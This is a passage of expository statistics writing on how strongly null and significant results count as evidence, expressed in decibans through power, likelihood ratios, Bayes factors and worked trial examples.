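Altman and Bland also describe the trials of streptokinase and similar drugs, which dissolve clots after a heart attack. Only 5 of the 24 trials had significant results, and doctors were slow to appreciate the treatment, although the pooled data showed a 22% reduction in mortality. If each trial had 20% power, the 19 null results add up to −14 decibans and the 5 significant ones to +30. Counting 19 trials against 5 misses this difference because it gives every result equal weight.

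Bayesians reply that the slogan, taken literally, is false. *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* (Stephens, 2011) gives essentially the proof above and sets out three conditions for it. The reader must not already be certain, the evidence sought must be more probable if the hypothesis is true than if it is false, and the reader must take account of everything else they know. For example, a lack of bear tracks in the snow around a cabin is evidence that no bear has visited. It isn't evidence if a friend staying in the cabin covers up any bear tracks, or if nobody looked. In both cases, the chance of finding tracks is the same whether or not a bear visited, so the search has power equal to α.

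Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* applies the argument to a real case. In February 1942 Earl Warren, later governor of California, told a congressional hearing that the lack of sabotage by Japanese-Americans was "the most ominous sign in our whole situation", because it suggested that they were saving it for a coordinated attack. The lack of sabotage was actually evidence against a secret group of saboteurs, because it was more probable if no such group existed, even though a group might well have waited. If saboteurs had a 90% probability of waiting through those first weeks, and there was certain to be no sabotage without them, the weight was −0.5 decibans, which is weak evidence.

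A search that could have found an effect but didn't is always some evidence that the effect is absent, but a weak search provides almost none. The slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is therefore wrong about the direction of the evidence, though often right that there is little of it. Altman and Bland's advice is compatible with this. When told that "there is no evidence that A causes B", they suggest first asking whether there is any information at all and, if there is, looking at the size of the association as well as the p-value.

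Brewer's *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?* challenges the probabilistic view, and specifically the claim that absence counts only when finding evidence was highly expected. Scientists who study the deep past argue from absence even though they rarely expect to find evidence, and Brewer thinks this is reasonable because it gives them a framework for investigating related hypotheses. The formula doesn't require a high expectation of finding evidence. If an event would have left a trace at one site in twenty, and nothing else leaves such traces, one empty site is worth −0.2 decibans and fifty are worth −11. Adding the sites up this way assumes they are independent, which is false if the same erosion destroyed the traces everywhere, so related hypotheses such as erosion do matter.

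A null result can also look more informative than it is because the effect was already improbable. *The Certainty Bound* (2026) models psychology before its recent reforms with 35% power, α = 0.05 and a 10% prior probability that a tested effect is real. A null result is then 93% likely to be correct and a significant one only 44%, so the paper concludes that null results are more informative. They are more reliable, but the probability of no effect was already 90% before the study, and a null result raises it by only three percentage points. As evidence for an effect, a null result has a weight of −1.6 decibans, compared with +8.5 for a significant result.

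### One null result has a different weight for each effect size

A null result is stronger evidence against some effect sizes than others, because a study's power depends on the size of the effect. Suppose a study compares two groups of 63 people and has 80% power to detect a difference of 0.5 standard deviations in a two-sided test at α = 0.05. The table shows how strongly a null result from this study counts against differences of other sizes.

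| True difference, in standard deviations | Power | Weight of a null result | 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% | −0.2 | 49.0% |
| 0.2 | 20% | −0.8 | 45.7% |
| 0.25 | 29% | −1.3 | 42.8% |
| 0.4 | 61% | −3.9 | 29.1% |
| 0.5 | 80% | −6.8 | 17.4% |
| 0.6 | 92% | −10.7 | 7.8% |
| 0.8 | 99.4% | −22.1 | 0.6% |

Each row compares one exact difference with zero, and the 50% applies to a reader who considered the two equally likely before the study. A reader who thought a difference of 0.5 as likely as none should now give it a probability of 17%, while one who expected a difference of 0.1 has learned almost nothing. They may disagree about whether the study "refuted" the effect and both be right, because they expected effects of different sizes.

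A null result provides much weaker evidence against smaller effects because power depends on the effect size multiplied by the square root of the number of participants. A study needs four times as many people to provide the same evidence against an effect half as large. To get −6.8 decibans against a difference of 0.1, it would need about 1,570 people in each group, compared with 63 for a difference of 0.5.

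Two null results can therefore share a label and have almost nothing else in common. Tan (2026), in *Two Kinds of Nothing*, imagines two studies of an economic outcome for which effects start to matter at 0.1. One has a 95% confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.04 and the other from −0.45 to 0.48. Tan calls the narrow one a "bounded" null, because it excludes every effect that matters, and the wide one a "vacuous" null. (Tan gives both a p-value of about 0.5, but the wide interval implies about 0.95.)

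You can calculate a study's standard error from the width of its interval, and then its power to detect a given effect. The study with the narrow interval would almost never miss an effect of 0.1, so its null result shifts the evidence for that effect by about −56 decibans, although a figure that large depends on the normal approximation being accurate far into the tail. The study with the wide interval has only 7% power to detect the same effect, so its null result shifts the evidence by −0.1 decibans.

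### Cohen's proposal

The psychologist Jacob Cohen, whose textbook helped popularize power analysis, proposed a way to draw a firm conclusion from a null result. Researchers choose a negligible effect size, Δ, and recruit enough participants to have high power to detect it. If the result is not significant, they conclude that the true effect is smaller than Δ. Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, quote Cohen's claim that this conclusion is "significant at the β level", where β is 1 − power, the probability of missing an effect of size Δ.

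The formula supports part of this. With α and β both at 0.05, a null result gives an effect of size Δ a weight of −12.8 decibans. The evidence against larger effects is even stronger, so "smaller than Δ" is the right kind of conclusion.

But β is not the probability that the conclusion is wrong. For a reader who starts by giving Δ and zero a 50% chance each, the probability of Δ after a null result is β / (1 − α + β). This happens to be close to β. It is 17.4% when β is 20% and α is 5%, and exactly 5% when both are 5%. For a reader who starts at 90% for Δ, as in the ranitidine example, the probability is 65% when β is 20% and α is 5%. Hoenig and Heisey raise a similar objection based on classical statistics, which does not allow probability statements about the true effect.

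The conclusion also depends on the choice of Δ. A study with 63 people per group and 80% power for a difference of 0.5 might support the claim that the effect is smaller than 0.5. But few psychologists would call a difference of 0.4 negligible, and the null result shifts the evidence for a difference of that size by only −3.9 decibans. Showing that an effect is below 0.1 with 95% power takes about 2,600 people per group. Cohen's rule requires high power against a negligible effect, so high power against a large effect does not satisfy it.

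Hoenig and Heisey add that Cohen's procedure assumes the study achieved its planned power. Suppose the researchers planned for 80% power, but the measurements' standard deviation was 50% larger than expected. Power drops to 46%, and a null result shifts belief by −2.5 decibans instead of −6.8.

They also object that the procedure does not use the estimate. In one of their examples, an estimate of 2 with a standard error of 1.0255 just misses significance. Power against a true effect of 4 is 97.4%, so the null result alone counts 15.6 decibans against an effect of 4 relative to no effect. Yet the 95% confidence interval, −0.01 to 4.01, includes 4, and the estimate is equally likely under either effect because it lies exactly halfway between 0 and 4.

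Greenland (2012), in *Nonsignificance Plus High Power Does Not Imply Support for the Null*, warns that a study with 90% power can give a null result even when its data favour the effect, and even if the researchers fixed the effect size beforehand. The philosopher Deborah Mayo, discussing the paper in a 2016 blog post that reuses its title, blamed the problem on misuse of power analysis, not on the method itself. The verdict weight leaves out the estimate, so a reader who has the estimate should use it.

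Hoenig and Heisey point out that under Cohen's rule, the more precise a study is, the closer its estimate must be to zero before researchers can call the effect negligible. Better data should make it easier to show that an effect is small. Suppose researchers measure a difference of 0.03 standard deviations with a standard error of 0.01. The effect is tiny and precisely measured, but they can't call it negligible under Cohen's rule because the result is significant. Equivalence tests avoid this problem by directly testing whether the effect lies within a stated range around zero.

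In *Power and Negative Results* (2012), the philosopher Edouard Machery argued that a test's power can justify accepting the null hypothesis, but that neither power nor the p-value measures the strength of evidence. The formula is consistent with the second claim. Power alone does not determine the weight of a null result, since one with 80% power is worth −6.8 decibans at α = 0.05 but only −4.0 at α = 0.5.

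Power can justify a policy of accepting the null hypothesis after every null result only if real effects are not too common, or if power is high enough to make up for how common they are. With 80% power, researchers who follow this policy will miss 20% of the real effects they test. If they use a 5% significance level, about 17% of their acceptances will be wrong when half the effects they test are real, and 65% when nine in ten are.

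### Why power must not come from the result

All the calculations so far use the power to detect an effect size chosen without looking at the result. Some researchers instead calculate "observed power", the power their study would have if the true effect equaled their estimate. Hoenig and Heisey found articles in 19 scientific journals that recommended power calculations after a null result, and some widely used statistics programs supplied observed power automatically. Advocates of this method held that a null result supports the null hypothesis if observed power is high, but leaves the question open if it is low.

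Hoenig and Heisey show that observed power only restates the p-value. Let z be the estimate divided by its standard error, and let z_α be the value that z must exceed to be significant in a one-sided test. If the true effect equals the estimate, repeating the study would give values scattered normally around z, and the probability of exceeding z_α is

observed power = 1 − Φ(z_α − z)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The only thing in this expression that comes from the data is z, and z also determines the p-value. When p is exactly 0.05 at α = 0.05, z equals z_α, and a repeat is equally likely to land on either side of the threshold, so observed power is 50%. Any null result has a smaller z and therefore lower observed power. In this test, the combination that the advocates were looking for, a null result with high observed power, cannot occur.

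The table gives observed power for a two-sided test at α = 0.05, where the relation is almost the same. The last column shows the weight someone would get by mistakenly using observed power in the formula for a null verdict.

| p-value | Observed power | Mistaken weight |
|---|---|---|
| just above 0.05 | 50% | −2.8 |
| 0.10 | 38% | −1.8 |
| 0.20 | 25% | −1.0 |
| 0.50 | 10% | −0.3 |
| 0.80 | 6% | −0.03 |
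| 1.00 | 5% | 0 |

Judging null results by their observed power ranks them backwards. An estimate of exactly zero, which has a p-value of 1, appears to provide no evidence that the effect is absent, while an estimate that barely missed significance appears to provide the most. Hoenig and Heisey call this the "power approach paradox".

The formula fails here because a likelihood ratio compares two hypotheses that stay fixed whatever the result, whereas observed power changes the alternative hypothesis to match each result. It also fails Turing's check, because the factor in favour of a non-existent effect averages about 1.5 instead of 1 when someone uses observed power to weigh both significant and null results. The data are also never more probable under zero effect than under an effect equal to the estimate, so they cannot be evidence against that effect.

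Hoenig and Heisey extend the criticism to power calculated after the study at a fixed effect size, but their argument here is weaker. They compare two experiments with the same estimate but different precision. Suppose the estimate is 1.4 in both, and the standard error is 1 in the precise experiment and 2 in the noisy one. Neither result is significant in a one-sided test at α = 0.05. If the true effect is 3.29, the precise experiment has 95% power and the noisy one 50%, so by the power calculation the precise experiment is better evidence for the null hypothesis. But its p-value is 0.08, and the noisy experiment's is 0.24. Hoenig and Heisey read the lower p-value as stronger evidence against the null hypothesis, and they call the conflict nonsensical.

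The conflict disappears once the alternative is specified as 3.29. An estimate of 1.4 is closer to 0 than to 3.29, so it favors 0, and a more precise estimate favors it more strongly. The exact weights for 3.29 over 0 are −3.5 decibans from the precise experiment and −0.9 from the noisy one. The power calculation ranked the two experiments correctly, but its verdict weights of −12.8 and −2.8 exaggerate the evidence. The p-value measures how surprising the data are if the effect is zero and takes no account of 3.29.

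Calculating power after a study is therefore legitimate if the effect size comes from outside the study's data, such as from a theory's prediction or the smallest effect that would change a decision. The standard error can come from the data, because it measures how precise the study turned out to be. Tan recommends that authors state and justify the smallest effect that matters before they present their results. Otherwise, anyone can choose an effect size that suits their argument. With the 63-person groups in the earlier table, an author could make the null result look decisive by quoting its power against a difference of 0.8, while a critic could dismiss it by quoting its power against 0.1.

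### How often authors treat non-significance as no effect

In *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025) examined 599 articles whose discussion sections mentioned a null result. The articles were published in ten psychology journals in 2009, 2015 and 2021. Murphy and colleagues estimate that 81% of such articles presented a null result as the absence of an effect. Only about 5% discussed in any detail the possibility that the study had missed a real effect. Earlier surveys of psychology articles, which used different methods, put the rate of misreading at 38%, 63% and 72%.

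The 81% is probably too high. It includes past-tense statements, such as "there was no difference between the groups", which may be loose descriptions of the sample. When an article discussed several null results, the researchers picked the statement they found most revealing, which was often the mistaken one. Pairs of coders agreed only 79% of the time on whether a statement was a misreading. A safer figure is the 58% of articles that made a claim about people in general, such as "men do not have more self-control than women", although coders often disagreed about that category too.

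Murphy and colleagues also count a claim of no effect as a mistake regardless of the study's statistical power, and a few of these claims may have had good evidence. But none of the 599 articles stated the smallest effect its authors would consider important, so readers cannot tell which effects a null result is supposed to be evidence against.

Economists write in much the same way. Fitzgerald (2024), in *The Need for Equivalence Testing in Economics*, collected 279 claims of no effect from the abstracts of 158 articles published in five leading journals between 2020 and 2023. Almost 73% said that an effect was absent or negligible without mentioning statistical significance, the size of the estimate or a lack of evidence. Only ten used the more cautious "there is no evidence that". Fitzgerald could reanalyse 876 of the estimates behind these claims, and 32% of them had less than 50% power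 to detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations. At that power, a null result provides less than 3 decibans of evidence against such an effect, and a reader who initially gave the effect a 50% probability should still give it more than a third.

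## How does the exact result change the weight that the verdict gives?

In a study with 80% power, an estimate of exactly zero and one that barely missed significance both have a verdict weight of −6.8 decibans, although only the first looks like the result of a treatment that does nothing. The weight of the exact result can be far stronger than that, or have the opposite sign.

### The formula

The calculation uses two numbers. The first, z, is the estimate divided by its standard error. The second, A, is the average value z would take if the effect had the stated size. Unless the study is very small, z follows a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred at 0 if there is no effect and at A if the effect has the stated size.

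The likelihood ratio is the height of the second curve at the observed z, divided by the height of the first. Perneger (2021), in *How to use likelihood ratios to interpret evidence from randomized trials*, works through the algebra for readers of medical journals:

likelihood ratio = e^(−(z − A)²/2) / e^(−z²/2) = e^(zA − A²/2)

Expanding the square in the numerator produces a z² term that cancels with the one in the denominator. One natural unit is 4.34 decibans, so:

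exact weight = 4.34 × (zA − A²/2) decibans

The bracket also equals A × (z − A/2), so the result favours the effect if the estimate is more than halfway from zero to the stated effect. If the estimate is less than halfway, the result favours no effect, and at exactly halfway the weight is zero. The formula does not include the significance threshold.

### A study with 80% power

In a two-sided test at α = 0.05, a result is significant when z is beyond 1.96. For 80% power, A has to be 0.84 above that threshold, which makes it 2.8. The table shows the weights for different results from such a study. (A negative z means that the estimate points away from the predicted effect.)

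| z | p-value | Verdict weight | Exact weight | 50% becomes, by the exact weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 0.32 | −6.8 | −29.2 | 0.1% |
| 0 | 1.00 | −6.8 | −17.0 | 2% |
| 0.84 | 0.40 | −6.8 | −6.8 | 17% |
| 1.4 | 0.16 | −6.8 | 0 | 50% |
| 1.9 | 0.057 | −6.8 | +6.1 | 80% |
| 1.96 | 0.05 | +12.0 | +6.8 | 83% |
| 2.8 | 0.005 | +12.0 | +17.0 | 98% |

An estimate of zero is much stronger evidence against the effect than a null verdict alone. At z = 1.4, the result doesn't shift belief, because the estimate is equally probable with and without the effect. At z = 1.9, the result is still null, but it multiplies the odds that the effect exists by 4. Moving from z = 1.9 to z = 1.96 changes the weight of the exact result by only 0.7 decibans, but it changes the weight of the verdict by 18.8 decibans because the verdict goes from null to significant.

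In this study, a null result favours the effect when z is between 1.4 and 1.96. If the effect exists, z falls in that range in 12% of repetitions, which is 60% of all null results. If there is no effect, only 6% of null results fall in that range.

The verdict weight is still correct for a reader who knows only the verdict, because it comes from an average over the possible exact results, as the rejection ratio does for significant results. If there is no effect, the exact Bayes factors of the possible null results average 0.20/0.95 = 0.21, or −6.8 decibans, but individual factors range from almost 0 to 4.8.

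When power exceeds 97.5%, A is greater than 3.92, so the halfway point is above 1.96. Every null result then favours no effect, and so do some significant results.

### Reading the weight off a published trial

Few papers report z or A, but both follow from the estimate and its 95% confidence interval. A 95% interval is 3.92 standard errors wide, so dividing its width by 3.92 gives the standard error. Dividing the estimate by the standard error gives z, and dividing the stated effect by it gives A. For ratios, such as a hazard ratio (the rate of an event in one group divided by the rate in the other), these calculations use the logarithms of the estimate, the interval's limits and the stated effect. Perneger recommends using the effect that the researchers assumed in choosing their sample size as the stated effect, because they specified it before they saw the data.

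His third example is a trial of hydroxychloroquine in patients in hospital with COVID-19. The outcome was how soon they tested negative for the virus. The researchers had planned for a hazard ratio of 1.43, meaning that the drug would speed up negative tests by 43%. They observed 0.85, slightly slower than without the drug, with an interval from 0.58 to 1.23. The calculation goes as follows:

standard error = (ln 1.23 − ln 0.58) / 3.92 = 0.192

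z = ln 0.85 / 0.192 = −0.85

A = ln 1.43 / 0.192 = 1.86

zA − A²/2 = −3.32

The likelihood ratio is e^(−3.32) = 0.036, or 27.6 to 1 in favour of no effect, and the weight is −14.4 decibans. Someone who had thought the two hypotheses equally likely should now give the planned benefit a probability of 3.5%. The trial's conclusion was only that the drug had not significantly raised the chance of a negative test, and Perneger rightly considers the evidence stronger than that. The non-significant verdict alone would have given a weight of −2.5 decibans, because the trial had only about 46% power at the precision it achieved.

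The table compares this trial with Perneger's other two examples, with signs set so that positive values mean benefit. The verdict weights use the power that A implies for a two-sided test at α = 0.05.

| Trial | Estimate | Stated effect | z | A | Verdict weight | Exact weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community programme for high blood pressure | 5.17 mm Hg lower | 5 mm Hg lower | 5.17 | 5.00 | +13.0 | +58.0 |
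| Pembrolizumab for head and neck cancer | Hazard ratio for death 0.80 | 0.70 | 2.13 | 3.41 | +12.7 | +6.3 |
| Hydroxychloroquine for COVID-19 | Hazard ratio for a negative test 0.85 | 1.43 | −0.85 | 1.86 | −2.5 | −14.4 |

The first two trials were both significant, and their verdict weights are almost the same, but their exact weights differ by more than 50 decibans. After the blood pressure trial, even someone who had given the programme a 1 in 100 chance of producing a 5-point reduction, as opposed to none, should be 99.98% sure that it does. After the cancer trial, a sceptic who had given a hazard ratio of 0.70, as opposed to 1, a 20% chance should now give it about 52%. An observed hazard ratio of 0.84 in that trial would have been no evidence either way, because it is halfway between 1 and 0.70 on the logarithmic scale.

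The same method compares any two effect sizes. For two alternatives with expected values A and B, the bracket becomes z(A − B) − (A² − B²)/2. The blood pressure trial favours a reduction of 5 points over one of 2.5 by 34.8 to 1, or 15.4 decibans.

An exact weight, like a verdict weight, depends on the stated effect. The hydroxychloroquine trial provides only −2.4 decibans against a hazard ratio of 1.1, and it slightly favours a harmful effect over none. Halsey (2025), in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, quotes a scale from the statistician Richard Royall, on which a ratio of 8 (9 decibans) is moderately strong evidence and 32 (15 decibans) is strong. The hydroxychloroquine result falls just short of strong.

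Perneger warns against setting A equal to the observed z, which has the same fault as observed power. He compares it to firing at a barn and then painting the target around the hole.

### Low power with strong evidence, and high power with none

A low-powered study can still produce a null result that counts heavily against an effect, as the hydroxychloroquine trial did. Dienes and Mclatchie give an example from psychology in *Four reasons to prefer Bayesian analyses over significance testing*. An earlier experiment had found that Asian-American women answered 5% more questions correctly on a maths test after a reminder of their Asian identity. Moon and Roeder repeated it with about 50 women in each group, which gave them 24% power. They found a 4% difference in the opposite direction (p = 0.25).

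The verdict is worth only −1.0 decibans. The standard error was 3.48%, so A is 1.44, z is −1.15, and the exact weight for a 5% improvement is −11.7 decibans. Dienes and Mclatchie report a Bayes factor of 0.31, or −5.1 decibans, because they average over a range of possible improvements in which small ones count most. Both results are much stronger evidence than the verdict. But an estimate in the wrong direction is not always strong evidence, since the same estimate with twice the standard error would have given only −2.9 decibans.

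Dienes and Mclatchie's example of the opposite case is less convincing. In the original experiment, people who recalled behaving unethically judged the room to be 13.3 watts darker than people who recalled behaving ethically. Brandt and colleagues repeated it with 121 people and reported more than 90% power to detect the original effect, but found a difference of 5.5 watts (p = 0.87). Dienes and Mclatchie point out that 5.5 is almost halfway between 0 and 13.3, so it can't favour either value, and their Bayes factor is 0.97.

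The arithmetic is right, but the study did not have high power to detect 13.3 watts. Its standard error was 32.2 watts, compared with about 4.9 in the original, because the answers varied far more. A is therefore only 0.41, so the power was about 7%. The power is 90% only for an effect the same size as the original in standard deviations, about 0.63. For that effect, A is about 3.5 and the same null result is worth about −23 decibans. The result is strong evidence against an effect of 0.63 standard deviations but almost no evidence about one of 13.3 watts, so a reader has to decide which of the two the theory predicts.

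Their general principle is still correct, as Hoenig and Heisey's example of a null estimate halfway between 0 and 4 showed.

A study with high power can also give weak evidence when the alternative is vague. In another of their cases, people who had washed their hands judged a moral dilemma 1.11 points less severely on a seven-point scale. A replication with more than 99% power found a difference of 0.15. The exact formula gives about −34 decibans for that result when the alternative is an effect of 1.11. Dienes and Mclatchie's Bayes factor is 0.37, or only −4.3 decibans, because their alternative includes many effects too small for the replication to rule out.

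### Why p = 0.05 does not mean odds of 19 to 1

Someone who reads p = 0.05 as odds of 19 to 1 (0.95 to 0.05) that the effect is real commits a version of the fallacy that Good described. If they started at 50%, this reading would make the result worth 12.8 decibans.

One problem is that a p-value also includes more extreme results, which did not happen. A result with p = 0.05 is the least extreme of the results included. *The reproducibility of research and the misinterpretation of p-values* distinguishes a "p-less-than" calculation, which uses all of these results, from a "p-equals" calculation, which uses only the observed value. For a study with 80% power, the p-less-than calculation gives a likelihood ratio of 16, the same as the verdict, while the p-equals calculation gives 4.8 at z = 1.96.

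*Calibration of p Values for Testing Precise Null Hypotheses* (Sellke, Bayarri and Berger, 2001) compares how often p-values fall between 0.04 and 0.05 with and without an effect. If there is no effect, every p-value is equally likely, so 1% of them fall in that range. If there is an effect, the share depends on A and peaks at about 3.7%, when A is close to 2. A p-value in that range therefore multiplies the odds of an effect by at most 3.7, or 5.7 decibans. When A is 4, only about 0.5% of p-values fall there, so the same p-value favours no effect by about 2 to 1.

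Sellke and colleagues also simulated long series of drug trials in which half the drugs had a negligible effect. Among drugs with a p-value very close to 0.05, at least 23% had a negligible effect, whatever effects the other drugs had, and typically close to half did. Among all the drugs with p below 0.05, the minimum was 4.8%. They call it an "egregious mistake" to report p < 0.05 when the actual value is 0.049.

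These figures use two-sided p-values and ignore the direction of the estimate. If the researchers predicted the direction and the estimate agrees, the factor roughly doubles, because half of the equally extreme results that chance produces would point the other way. Even then, the odds can't reach 19 to 1, because the exact weight is largest when A equals z, where it is 4.34 × z²/2 decibans. At p = 0.05 that maximum is 8.3 decibans, or odds of 6.8 to 1, and a result reaches it only if the effect size happens to match the estimate exactly.

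### A limit that needs only the p-value

Many papers report a p-value without enough detail to calculate A. Sellke and colleagues derive a limit on the Bayes factor for such cases:

Bayes factor in favour of an effect ≤ 1 / (−e × p × ln p), for p below 1/e = 0.37

The upper limit on the Bayes factor comes from treating the p-value itself as the data. If there is no effect, p is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so its density is 1. If there is an effect, small p-values should be more common, which can be modeled with a simple family of curves, k × p^(k − 1), with k between 0 and 1. The Bayes factor for a given k is the height of its curve at the observed p. That height is greatest when k = −1/ln p, and substituting this value gives the limit. For p above 0.37, the best choice is k = 1, so the limit is a factor of 1, or 0 decibans.

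The table compares the limit with the mistaken reading of p and with the most that any single effect size could achieve in a predicted direction. All figures are in decibans.

| Two-sided p-value | Mistaken reading, (1 − p)/p | Best single effect size | Limit from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +9.5 | +5.9 | +2.0 |
| 0.05 | +12.8 | +8.3 | +3.9 |
| 0.01 | +20.0 | +14.4 | +9.0 |
| 0.005 | +23.0 | +17.1 | +11.4 |
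| 0.001 | +30.0 | +23.5 | +17.3 |

The limit applies only if the p-value is valid, which means uniformly distributed when there is no effect. An effect of zero, or very near it, must also be a serious possibility. Bayarri and colleagues give the example of adding steroids to chemotherapy, where the steroids might well do nothing for the cancer. By contrast, nobody would expect chemotherapy and a new radiation treatment to be exactly equal, so researchers comparing them should test which is better.

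The third condition is that p-values under the alternative must be increasingly concentrated near zero. Given that p is below some small value, the chance that it is also below half that value must rise as the value shrinks. Alternatives that spread over effects of different sizes, with smaller ones more likely, generally meet this condition or come close. An alternative with a single effect size may not, which is why the third column of the table exceeds the fourth, and why the study with 80% power could yield 6.8 decibans at p = 0.05.

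Sellke (2017), in *On the Interpretation of P-Values*, found that the formula works well for tests based on z and for two-sided t-tests with degrees of freedom (roughly, the number of observations) at least in the teens. With only 3 degrees of freedom and p = 0.001, the true maximum can be more than 2.5 times the formula's value, or 4 decibans higher. Sellke also suggests three-quarters of the limit as a rough estimate of the Bayes factor when p is between 0.001 and 0.05 and power is moderate. At p = 0.05, this estimate is 2.7 decibans.

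The exact weight may be far below the limit when power is low. For example, Bayarri and colleagues construct a test of whether a single measurement comes from a distribution with a variance of 1 or 1.1, which is hard to tell from one measurement. With p = 0.001, the limit is 17.3 decibans, but the exact weight is 1.9. In their experiment on identity and patience, which also had p = 0.001, the verdict weight was 5.8 decibans. The exact formula gives about 13 for the effect size they assumed, so the verdict understated the evidence, though by less than the limit of 17.3 would suggest.

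For null results, the formula limits only the evidence in favour of an effect. Under these conditions, a p-value of 0.2 can favour an effect by at most 0.6 decibans, but it may count against an effect by any amount, depending on the size of the effect and the precision of the study.

### The HIV vaccine trial

A trial in Thailand shows how a verdict can overstate the evidence for an effect. Researchers gave 8,197 people two HIV vaccines in sequence and 8,198 people a placebo. Neither vaccine had worked alone. The vaccine group had 51 infections and the placebo group had 74, which gives a z of 2.06 and a one-sided p-value of 0.02. The researchers had calculated a power of 45% for a one-sided test at α = 0.05, so the verdict ratio was 0.45/0.05 = 9, or 9.5 decibans.

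Bayarri and colleagues calculated the Bayes factor from the data. The study team had considered any efficacy between −20% (a harmful vaccine) and 60% equally likely, and averaging over that range gives a factor of 4.0, or 6.0 decibans. If larger effects are assumed to be no more likely than smaller ones, the factor is at most 5.6, or 7.5 decibans. A single effect size chosen to match the data gives 8.35, or 9.2 decibans. No alternative reaches the verdict's 9 to 1, let alone the 50 to 1 that someone might wrongly infer from p = 0.02.

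The verdict ratio was too high because this result was not far past the threshold. Under the study team's assumptions, the Bayes factor is about 2 for a result exactly at the threshold and 35 for a z of 3. The verdict ratio of 9 is the average Bayes factor over all significant results when the vaccine does nothing. The trial also shows that the p-value formula can give a slightly low limit in a one-sided test. Its upper limit on the Bayes factor is 4.7, but a reasonable alternative can reach 5.6.

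### When a significant result supports the null hypothesis

For a given p-value, the formula gives the same result for 100 observations as for a million. *A universal robust bound for the intrinsic Bayes factor* (2024) criticises this because a real Bayes factor changes with the sample size. Sellke had already answered that it is sometimes unclear what the sample size is. But when the sample is very large, a significant result can still favour no effect.

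Good proves this with an urn that contains 100 balls, some black and some white. A gambler draws one ball at a time and puts it back. The null hypothesis is that exactly 50 of the balls are black. After 90,000 draws, 45,300 have been black, 300 more than the null hypothesis predicts. The standard deviation is half the square root of 90,000, or 150, so z is 2 and the two-sided p-value is 0.0455. A researcher who follows the 5% rule would conclude that the urn does not hold equal numbers of black and white balls.

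The number of black balls has to be whole, however, so the nearest alternative on that side is 51. With 51 black balls, the expected number of black draws is 45,900, which is 900 above the null hypothesis's prediction. A is therefore 900/150 = 6, and the exact weight is:

4.34 × (2 × 6 − 6²/2) = 4.34 × (−6) = −26 decibans

The observed 45,300 is a little too high for 50 black balls and much too low for 51, and the data favour 50 by about 400 to 1. Every other alternative fits worse, with a weight of −130 decibans for 49 black balls and −208 for 52. The Bayes factor for "not 50" is an average of the factors for the alternatives, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. The result therefore supports the null hypothesis by at least 26 decibans, however someone divides the prior probability among the other numbers.

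The same p-value can have very different weights as the number of draws grows. The table gives the weight for 51 black balls rather than 50 at different numbers of draws, with z equal to 2 in every case.

| Draws | A | Exact weight for 51 over 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2 | +8.7 |
| 40,000 | 4 | 0 |
| 90,000 | 6 | −26 |
| 1,000,000 | 20 | −695 |

The argument is unusually clear for the urn because the proportion of black balls can't lie between 50% and 51%. If it could take any value, 50.33% would fit the data perfectly, and the data would favor it over the null hypothesis by 8.7 decibans. Good accepts that the argument is then less clear-cut, but it still shows that a given p-value is weaker evidence against the null hypothesis in a larger sample. As a rough correction, he suggests multiplying the p-value by the square root of N/100, where N is the sample size, and reading the result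 as if it came from a sample of 100. For 90,000 draws, this turns 0.0455 into 1.4, which is too large to be a probability.

Dienes and Mclatchie describe a similar case based on a real experiment. In the original study of 53 people, 75% of those who had held a cold pack chose a treat for themselves instead of for a friend, compared with 46% of those who had held a warm one. A replication with 861 people found a small, non-significant difference in the opposite direction. Dienes and Mclatchie imagine that it had instead found 53.5% and 46.5%, which would have been significant. Their Bayes factor for that result is only 1.56 (1.9 decibans) in favour of the effect, because they average over effects up to about twice the size of the original.

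The imaginary result would count far more heavily against an effect of exactly the original size. That effect is 9 standard errors from zero and the estimate is only 2, so the exact weight is −98 decibans, if the normal curve holds that far out. If the original study had found a difference of only 55% against 45%, the same result would give +7.1 decibans in favour of an effect of that size.

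## Which effect should "no effect" be compared with?

Verdict weights and exact weights both compare zero with one stated effect size, but few theories predict a single size. Someone who thinks a reading app helps children usually means that it helps somewhere between a little and a lot. The Bayes factor then has to be an average of likelihood ratios across those sizes, as it was for the two kinds of loaded die.

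### A calculation with three possible effects

Suppose the earlier study, with 63 people in each of two groups, finds a difference of 0.1 standard deviations. The standard error is 0.178, so z is 0.56 and the p-value is 0.57. Suppose also that the effect, if there is one, is equally likely to be 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. The exact-weight formula gives a likelihood ratio for each size.

| Possible effect | Likelihood ratio | Weight on its own | Ratio × 1/3 |
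|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.333 |
| 0.5 | 0.094 | −10.3 | 0.031 |
| 0.8 | 0.0005 | −32.8 | 0.0002 |

The last column adds up to 0.365, so the weight is −4.4 decibans. The data count heavily against an effect of 0.5 and almost rule out 0.8, but they fit 0.2 as well as they fit zero. Because 0.2 was given a third of the probability, the Bayes factor cannot fall below 1/3, or −4.8 decibans, however badly the other two sizes fit. If there is an effect, the probability that it is 0.2 is now 91%.

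The answer depends on how much probability each effect size gets. Shares of 60%, 30% and 10% give −2.0 decibans, while 10%, 30% and 60% give −8.9. The second set describes someone who expected a large effect, and the data count more strongly against a large effect than a small one.

These shares are a second kind of prior. The prior odds describe how likely an effect is, and the shares describe how large it would be if it existed. Researchers can report a weight of evidence without knowing a reader's prior odds, but they have to choose the shares.

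### How a wider alternative strengthens the same null result

Researchers usually spread the alternative over a smooth curve instead of three points. A common choice is a normal curve centred on zero, which makes small effects more likely than large ones. Its standard deviation, τ, determines how large the predicted effects tend to be, with about a third of them larger than τ in either direction.

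Lovric (2025), in *The Bayes Factor Reversal Paradox*, gives the averaged Bayes factor for this curve as a formula. Let k be τ² divided by the squared standard error. In decibans:

weight = 2.17 × z² × k/(1 + k) − 5 × log10(1 + k)

The first term is the alternative's gain from including effects close to the estimate, and the second is the penalty for spreading its predictions over many sizes. The gain cannot exceed 2.17 × z², the most that any single effect size could give, but the penalty grows without limit as τ increases. The table applies the formula to the estimate of 0.1 from the 63-person groups.

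| τ, in standard deviations | Weight | 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −1.4 | 42% |
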